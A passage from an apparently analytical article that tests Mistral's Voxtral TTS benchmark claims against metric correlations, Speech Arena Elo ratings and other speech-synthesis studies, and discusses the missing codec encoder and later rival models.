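| Hindi | 0.160 | −0.045 | 79.8% | +12.2 | −0.548 |
| Portuguese | 0.143 | −0.062 | 74.4% | +6.8 | −0.420 |
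| Dutch | 0.122 | −0.083 | 49.4% | −18.2 | +1.512 |

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. To calculate it, we add up the products in the last column and divide by a figure that reflects how widely the leads and win rates vary:

r = sum of products ÷ √(sum of squared lead differences × sum of squared win-rate differences)

r = −0.200 ÷ √(0.0246 × 1,312.5) ≈ −0.04

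The similarity leads therefore barely predict where Voxtral TTS had its highest win rates. English has the largest lead but only the sixth-highest win rate, while Hindi has a much smaller lead and the second-highest win rate. With only nine languages, though, the estimated correlation is very rough. Its 95% range runs from about −0.68 to 0.64, and leaving out Dutch alone would change the estimate to −0.48.

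The two tests also used different speakers and texts. The similarity scores come from two Common Voice speakers per language, whereas listeners heard clones of two well-known speakers made from high-quality recordings. Mistral could make a much better comparison by computing scores for the clips its listeners judged. The scores and the listeners' judgments still wouldn't match perfectly, because listeners also weighed naturalness and expressivity.

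### Word errors followed the votes more closely

The same calculation can be applied to the other two measures. For word error rate, the lead is Flash's rate minus Voxtral's, so a positive number favours Voxtral TTS.

| Voxtral's lead over Flash in | Correlation with win rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | −0.04 | −0.68 to 0.64 |
| UTMOS | 0.35 | −0.41 to 0.82 |
| Word error rate | 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.97 |

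Flash had a clearly lower error rate than Voxtral TTS in English, Italian, French and Dutch, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Voxtral TTS had its lowest win rates in these four languages, and among them its win rate fell as Flash's lead on errors grew.

Both results probably reflect how well each model speaks the language. A slightly wrong vowel or a misplaced stress can confuse a transcription program and also put off a native speaker. Listeners probably weren't voting on missing words, since one extra error in every hundred words would leave most clips unaffected.

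Nine languages are too few to establish this, especially as the pattern emerged from trying three measures after the votes were known. The error rates are also questionable, because *HeyGen Voice* found that most apparent errors on a ten-language version of the MiniMax set came from transcription and spelling disagreements, not from the speech. But random disagreements of this kind would normally weaken a correlation, so they don't easily explain one of 0.86.

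Results from other languages provide some support. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) compared automatic scores with listeners' ratings in ten languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Word error rate correlated strongly with the ratings in seven of them, and UTMOS in only three. Those three did not include Hindi, the only one of the ten languages that Voxtral TTS can generate.

### The two ElevenLabs models

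Liu and colleagues were surprised to find that Flash v2.5 beat v3 on most automatic measures, while v3 did better with listeners. Flash did win 21 of the 30 automatic comparisons (ten tests with three measures each), while v3 won seven and two were ties. The published evidence that v3 did better with listeners is weak.

A reversal would make sense, however, because ElevenLabs built v3 for expressive speech and none of the three measures directly scores expressiveness. An excited reading may even score lower on similarity if the speaker in the reference clip was calm.

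### How well the scores track human judgement in other studies

Similarity scores work well for telling different people apart, but much less well for measuring how closely a clone resembles its speaker. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of recordings and said whether both came from the same person. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, and the recordings included real speech, clones and blends of two voices.

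For pairs of real recordings, ECAPA-TDNN's scores correlated at 0.86 with the share of listeners who answered "same". When one recording was a clone of the person in the other, the correlation fell to 0.45. Having fewer votes for each clone explains only part of the fall, since a perfect measure could still have reached about 0.76. Listeners also called high-scoring synthetic voices "the same" less often than the results for real recordings would predict.

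Tang and Groh's listeners thought a clone and a real recording of its speaker were different people in 41% of responses, but they also made this mistake 31% of the time with two real recordings of one person. Most of the clones came from a single Cartesia model, and all were in American English, so the figures could differ for Voxtral TTS.

*HeyGen Voice* also reports similarity scores that disagreed with listeners' votes. HeyGen's voice-clone setting scored 0.739 for similarity to the reference and Cartesia scored 0.745, yet Cartesia won the listeners' votes on similarity by more than three to one. Inworld scored only 0.567, but listeners found it at least as close to the reference as HeyGen's voice-clone setting. Some of the disagreement is probably because the scores and votes came from different recordings and HeyGen removed background sound before computing the scores.

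Automatic measurements may also fail to capture differences in accent. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) tested Mandarin voice clones from ElevenLabs and two other companies. Listeners thought clones of accented speakers resembled the originals less than clones of standard speakers did, but the computed distances showed no reliable difference. Mistral's listeners considered accent, according to its launch post, so they may have noticed differences that the similarity score didn't capture.

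UTMOS has a weaker record and is poorly calibrated across languages. In Liu and colleagues' own results, all three models score about 4.3 in English and below 3 in French, a far larger difference than any between models in the same language. In German, Flash scores higher than Voxtral TTS on UTMOS, although listeners clearly preferred Voxtral TTS.

One reason is that UTMOS was trained on ratings of particular collections of speech. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) found that its scores matched listeners' ratings well on recordings from the contest that supplied its training data, but notably worse on another collection. In *UrgentMOS* (2026), the original UTMOS gave the higher score to the clip listeners preferred in 60% to 76% of pairs, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

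UTMOS scores can even contradict listeners' judgments. Girard and colleagues tested the original version and the second, which Mistral used, on their customer-service recordings. Listeners were less likely to judge a clip the more human of a pair if it had a higher score, and neither version predicted which agent people would rather talk to. Both versions also scored real actors below every synthetic system, although listeners found the actors the most human.

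### What happened when Mistral tuned the model

Mistral ran into the limits of these scores while choosing the guidance setting, α. At each step, the network that fills in the sound makes two predictions. One is guided by the larger network, which has processed the text and the reference clip, and the other is unguided. The model combines them:

combined prediction = α × guided + (1 − α) × unguided

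With α at 1, the model uses only the guided prediction. At Mistral's default of 1.2, the result is 20% further from the unguided prediction, which strengthens the influence of the text and clip.

Liu and colleagues kept α low because their listeners heard less of the text's emotion at high settings, even though word error rate and similarity kept improving. (UTMOS also improved according to a figure caption, but not according to the main text.) A team relying on similarity scores would have kept raising α and made the model less expressive. Mistral hasn't published the votes, so we can't tell how much expressiveness was lost.

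Mistral also used automatic scores to train Voxtral TTS. After the main training, it had the model produce several spoken versions of each text and sorted them into winners and losers using word error rate, similarity, UTMOS, steadiness of loudness and ratings from language models. It then trained the model to favour the winners. This makes the scores less independent as a test, because a model can learn to score higher without sounding better to people.

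Post-training changed similarity scores by no more than 0.01, far less than Voxtral's smallest lead over either rival. It raised UTMOS by 0.04 to 0.13, enough to affect some rankings. Voxtral TTS finished first or joint first on UTMOS in eight tests, but before post-training it was slightly behind at least one ElevenLabs model in three of them (English, Hindi and SEED-TTS).

Word error rate changed the most. It fell from 4.08% to 0.83% in German and from 5.01% to 3.22% in French, but rose from 3.39% to 4.99% in Hindi. Hindi was still one of Voxtral's best languages in the listening tests.

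## Do independent listening tests give the same ranking?

The Speech Arena, an independent English-language test that includes all four models, ranks them in almost the opposite order from Mistral's test. On 2 August 2026, ElevenLabs v3 was well ahead of Voxtral TTS in the Arena, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 was about level with Voxtral, and Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS was behind it. When Mistral gave the models no emotional cue, Gemini did best, followed by Voxtral TTS, v3 and Flash.

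Those arena ratings are for ready-made voices. No one appears to have independently checked the 68.4% win rate that Liu and colleagues report for cloned voices yet.

### How the Speech Arena works

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs the Speech Arena. Each voter hears two clips of the same text, in random order and without the models' names, and has to pick one. According to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the company converts all clips to the same loudness and format. It generates each clip once, so everyone votes on the same recordings.

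Most of the votes in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* come from a paid panel of native English speakers in the US or UK. Members of the public can also vote after listening to at least 3 seconds of each clip. The company compares the two groups' rankings as a check. It says it takes no payment from providers for listing a model or for a good result.

In the Provider Voice Arena, each model uses its provider's own voices. Artificial Analysis normally picks eight: two each of American women, American men, British women and British men. It favours voices the provider features prominently, leaves out highly stylised ones, and may use particular voices at the provider's request. The texts cover customer service, entertainment, knowledge sharing and digital assistants. Some contain strings of letters and digits, which are hard to read aloud well.

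Artificial Analysis combines the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each system a single number for its strength. The method assumes that the chance of one system beating another depends only on the gap between their numbers. The company finds the numbers that best fit all the votes and expresses them as Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. Because only the gaps matter, it fixes one older model, Zonos-v0.1, at 1,000 and rates the others relative to it.

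The table shows the ratings on 2 August from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, which then covered 92 models.

| Model | Rating (95% margin) | Place | Price per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs v3 | 1,173 (±12) | 10th | $100 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 1,081 (±11) | 35th | $50 |
| Voxtral TTS | 1,070 (±14) | 38th | $16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS (December 2025) | 1,037 (±13) | 59th | $9.20 |

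The leaderboard places Voxtral somewhere between 32nd and 47th. Its rating was steady over the summer. Artificial Analysis listed it at 1,077 on 11 June, in *Voxtral TTS Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis*, and at 1,081 on 22 June, in an earlier version of the leaderboard. Both figures are within the margin of error of the August rating.

Voxtral TTS still looks like good value in these results. Voters liked it about as much as Flash v2.5, and it was about a third of the price.

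### What the ratings mean as win rates

A gap between two Elo ratings gives an expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's rating − Voxtral's rating) ÷ 400))

ElevenLabs v3 is 103 points above Voxtral TTS, so Voxtral TTS's expected win rate against it is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(103/400)), or about 36%.

The next table compares the arena's figures with Mistral's. It uses Mistral's results from tests without an emotional cue, because Artificial Analysis runs each model in the standard way its provider recommends. The ranges combine the margins of the two ratings, which for v3 gives √(14² + 12²), or about 18 rating points.

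| Rival | Voxtral's expected win rate in the arena | Estimated 95% range | Voxtral's win rate in Mistral's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs v3 | 36% | 33–38% | 55.4% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 48% | 46–51% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 55% | 52–57% | 37.1% |

The arena figures are predicted from the fitted ratings, not counted from direct contests. Voxtral's 1,736 samples (apparently comparisons) were spread over many opponents and may have included only a few against v3. If voters preferred Voxtral TTS to v3 more often than the two models' ratings predict, the arena figures wouldn't show it. Such an effect seems unlikely to account for a difference of 20 percentage points.

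In its launch post, Mistral claimed "superior naturalness" over ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 and parity with ElevenLabs v3. According to the leaderboard page, arena voters choose the clip that sounds more natural, so their votes directly test both claims. The voters gave Voxtral TTS no lead over Flash v2.5 and placed it clearly behind v3.

### Could chance explain the disagreement?

Chance could explain the disagreement over Flash v2.5, but probably not those over v3 and Gemini. Suppose, pessimistically, that Mistral collected only 231 votes per comparison, 40% of them were ties, and the annotators' personal tastes doubled the margin of error. The difference between the two tests would then have a margin of error of 16 to 17 points for each rival. The results differ by 10 points for Flash, which is well within that margin, but by about 20 for v3 and 18 for Gemini, which is outside it.

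The disagreement must come from differences between the tests, which used different texts, voices, languages and voting rules. Which of these caused it is mostly conjecture, though simple arithmetic shows that the voting rules and languages can't fully explain it.

### Ties and the French voice

A listener who hears no difference can report a tie in Mistral's test but has to guess in the arena. Guessing pulls a win rate towards 50%, but it can't turn a win into a loss unless the guesses heavily favor the other model.

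If 40% of Mistral's comparisons with v3 were ties, v3 would have to win about 94% of the ties to bring Voxtral's win rate down to the arena's 36%. In the comparison with Gemini, Voxtral TTS would have to win about 81% of the ties to reach 55%. Neither result is plausible for pairs that listeners had called equally good or equally bad.

The arena's provider ratings cover only English, but one of the four Voxtral voices in Mistral's flagship test was French. Assuming that voice supplied a quarter of the untied votes, Voxtral TTS would have an English win rate of about 40% against v3 even if it had won every French comparison, which is still above the arena's figure. Under the same assumption, its English win rate against Gemini would be just under 50% even if it had lost every French comparison, which is still below the arena's figure. The real French results were surely less extreme, so language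 explains at most part of either difference.

The French voice could account for the whole difference with Flash v2.5 only if Voxtral TTS won about 88% of the French comparisons. In Mistral's cloning test, it won 54.4% of French comparisons.

### Mistral may have tested an older v3

The arena lists v3's release date as February 2026, so its voters heard the finished version. Mistral hasn't said whether its listeners heard that version or the earlier alpha.

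ElevenLabs reported that its test users preferred the finished version of v3 to the alpha 72% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 164 Elo points. Subtracting that from v3's arena rating would put the alpha at about 1,009. Voxtral TTS would then be expected to win about 59% of comparisons with the alpha, close to the 55.4% that Mistral measured.

The calculation is rough, because it combines two tests with different listeners and texts, and ElevenLabs has an interest in the 72% figure. But it shows that a difference in version alone could explain the disagreement over v3. If so, Mistral's claim of parity was out of date when it was published, because the finished v3 was already on sale. Mistral could settle this by saying which version it tested.

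Different model versions are a poor explanation for the disagreement over Gemini. Arena voters heard the December 2025 version, and Mistral may have used an earlier one. Voxtral TTS's 37.1% win rate against Gemini in Mistral's test implies that Gemini was about 92 points stronger, which would put it at roughly 1,162 on the arena's scale. If Mistral did use an earlier version, that version would have to be about 125 points better than the December update, which Google presented as an improvement.

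### Emotional and everyday texts

The emotional texts in Mistral's test are a better explanation for Gemini's different results. Of Mistral's 77 prompts, 66 had an expected emotion, while many arena texts are the kind a customer service line or digital assistant would read out.

Mistral's totals leave room for this. If ties were equally common for both kinds of prompt, the total win rate is:

total = (11 × neutral win rate + 66 × emotional win rate) ÷ 77

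If we assume that Voxtral TTS did exactly as well on the 11 neutral prompts as in the arena, we can calculate its win rate on the emotional prompts.

| Rival | Neutral prompts (assumed) | Emotional prompts (calculated) | Mistral's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs v3 | 36% | 59% | 55.4% |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 48% | 60% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | 55% | 34% | 37.1% |

Both tests' results could be accurate for the texts they used. Other evidence also makes the Gemini row believable. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked in the top five for expressiveness in Hume AI's benchmark, yet the December version ranked 59th in the arena. A model that is good at expressing emotion but ordinary at everyday reading would produce that pattern.

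The v3 row is harder to believe. The calculation requires v3 to have done worse against Voxtral TTS on emotional lines than on everyday ones, but an expressive model like v3 should have done better. Mistral withheld v3's emotion tags in this setting, which may have flattened its delivery, but a difference in version seems the simpler explanation.

Artificial Analysis calculates separate ratings for each category of text. If emotional texts explain the Gemini result, Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS should do better against Voxtral TTS in Entertainment than in Customer Service. This comparison would only partly test the explanation, because entertainment scripts aren't all emotional.

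### Different voices

The choice of voices could have affected all three comparisons. Mistral's test used only three English voices per model, whereas the arena normally uses eight. Girard and colleagues found that voices from the same system can differ a good deal in appeal, so a few attractive Voxtral voices, or a few dull ones from a rival, could shift a result noticeably.

There is no direct evidence that this happened, and outsiders can't check because Mistral hasn't named the rivals' voices. Differences in loudness may also have affected Mistral's test, whereas Artificial Analysis evens them out.

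For someone choosing an English voice for everyday texts, the arena is the better guide because it uses more voices and its operator doesn't sell any of the models. Someone producing English or French audio drama has more reason to look at Mistral's results, because the texts in its tests are closer to that kind of work.

### When every model uses the same cloned voices

Artificial Analysis also runs a Controlled Voice Arena, in which all the models clone the same reference recordings, so a provider can't win votes by hiring a more appealing speaker. The English test uses eight professionally recorded voices, with the same mix of men, women and accents as the Provider Voice Arena.

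Models that can take the full reference recording receive all of it, and the rest get a shorter cut, typically 5 to 15 seconds. This avoids a possible weakness of Mistral's cloning test, where Flash v2.5 may have had much less audio than ElevenLabs recommends.

The Controlled Voice Arena also covers Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Japanese, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese, Arabic and Vietnamese. Each language has one male and one female reference voice, and native speakers vote. Voxtral TTS supports English and six of these languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Portuguese, Arabic and German, the five in which Mistral's listeners clearly preferred its clones to Flash's. The arena doesn't cover Dutch or Italian, where Mistral's results were much closer.

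Ratings in those five languages would therefore be the most useful outside check on the cloning result. It is unclear whether Voxtral TTS has any. Artificial Analysis publishes a language's leaderboard only after models have enough comparisons for stable ratings, and it may leave out models with too few votes.

Converting Mistral's cloning results to Elo gaps shows how large they are:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate ÷ (1 − win rate))

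The overall 68.4% corresponds to about 134 points, roughly the gap between Flash v2.5 and third-place Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS on the August leaderboard for ready-made voices. The 87.8% for Spanish corresponds to about 343 points, roughly the gap between first place and 84th. These comparisons are only a guide to scale, because Mistral left out ties and guessing makes gaps in the arena smaller. But if Voxtral's lead in Spanish is anywhere near that large, even a small independent test should be enough to detect it.

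A good rating in the Controlled Voice Arena wouldn't confirm everything Mistral tested. Mistral asked its listeners to consider how closely each clone resembled the speaker. Artificial Analysis designed the arena to measure qualities such as naturalness, pronunciation and pacing, and its description of the voting doesn't mention playing voters the reference recording, so a pleasant clone that sounded little like the speaker could do well.

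The two arenas have separate ratings, so scores can't be compared between them. A higher Voxtral rating for cloned voices than for ready-made ones, for example, wouldn't mean that its clones were better.

### The Open TTS Leaderboard

The *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026), a newer comparison that the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face announced on 30 September, evaluates open-source speech models in multiple languages and includes voice cloning. It could eventually fill some of the gaps left by the Provider Voice Arena, which covers only English.

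Hugging Face describes the evaluation as "scalable", which probably means it uses computed scores, since paying listeners in many languages is slow and expensive. If so, the leaderboard can add evidence about intelligibility and computed voice likeness, but not about whether listeners prefer Voxtral TTS to ElevenLabs or Gemini. Nobody can produce a cloning score for Voxtral TTS from the files that Mistral released.

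### Why the public weights cannot clone a new voice

To imitate a speaker, Voxtral TTS first converts the reference clip into the codes it works with. Mistral's audio software, Voxtral Codec, has an encoder for this and a decoder that turns generated codes back into sound. Mistral released the decoder but not the encoder.

The downloadable version is therefore limited to its preset voices. vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, warns that a request containing a reference clip fails because the encoder's weights are missing. The presets still work, presumably because Mistral had already converted their recordings.

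According to Mistral, those presets come from speech collections such as EARS and CML-TTS, whose terms rule out commercial use, so the model's licence does too.

An outside team can test the preset voices on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, according to vLLM. If Mistral's flagship voices are among them, the team could repeat much of the flagship test with its own texts and listeners. It would have to pay for the ElevenLabs and Google recordings but could keep the Voxtral model unchanged indefinitely.

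For the cloning test, however, the team would have to send its reference clips to Mistral's own service. It couldn't inspect the model there or be sure that Mistral hadn't changed it since March. Training a replacement encoder might avoid this, but a poor clone could then result from the replacement instead of Mistral's model.

Withholding the encoder also makes it harder to clone people without their consent, which may be why Mistral did it. But an independent cloning test then depends on Mistral keeping the old model available. Mistral's documentation has listed that model as deprecated since 31 October, and if the company switches it off, outsiders won't be able to repeat the test properly.

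### How the models have changed since March

All three companies have replaced the models in Mistral's test, and rankings in the arena can change within months. Speechify's Simba 3.2 led the leaderboard on 2 August. By 13 October it had dropped to eighth or ninth, according to the company's own post, *Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard*.

Open models have improved too. In August, Voxtral TTS ranked third among the 15 open-weight models, behind Fish Audio S2 Pro and Step Audio EditX, and all 15 ranked below ElevenLabs v3. A later guide from the software company Pinggy placed the open-weight model Breeze TTS 2 above v3. The developer of Breeze TTS 2 released its weights on 25 August for research and non-commercial use.

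Google's progress is the clearest in the arena figures. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was rated 1,212 in August, 175 points above the December version of Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS. Its expected win rate is about 73% against the older model and 69% against Voxtral TTS.

Google then released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and a cheaper version, Flash-Lite, on 23 September. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* that Flash TTS supports 130 languages and Flash-Lite 101. Both can copy a voice from a 30-second recording, so a new voice-cloning test could include them.

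According to Deutscher, the two models ranked first and second in Hume AI's benchmark. They also beat several competitors in some languages on Voice Arena, a blind test in which native speakers choose between two clips.

ElevenLabs has moved from v3 to v4. V4 did better in the company's own blind tests, but results were more mixed in HeyGen's comparison of cloned voices.

Mistral launched Voxtral Mini TTS 3 on 20 October and says it covers more than 35 languages. The company also introduced Pro Voice, which adapts the system to one speaker using 30 minutes of audio. Pro Voice is much closer to ElevenLabs' professional cloning than to the cloning from few-second clips in the March test.

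Voxtral TTS's arena rating of 1,070 doesn't carry over to Voxtral Mini TTS 3. When a provider releases a substantially updated model, Artificial Analysis generates new clips and rates the model only on new votes. The new model may be much better than 1,070 suggests, but votes for the old one don't measure that.

Outsiders will also find the new model harder to examine. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026), a review by a French site that checks AI companies' claims, notes that none of the four models in the Voxtral 3 family can be downloaded, though businesses can arrange with Mistral's sales team to run them on their own servers. Le Recul compared Mistral's claims for the family with measurements by Artificial Analysis and found real progress, but it considered several of the claimed first places less clear than Mistral's announcement suggested.
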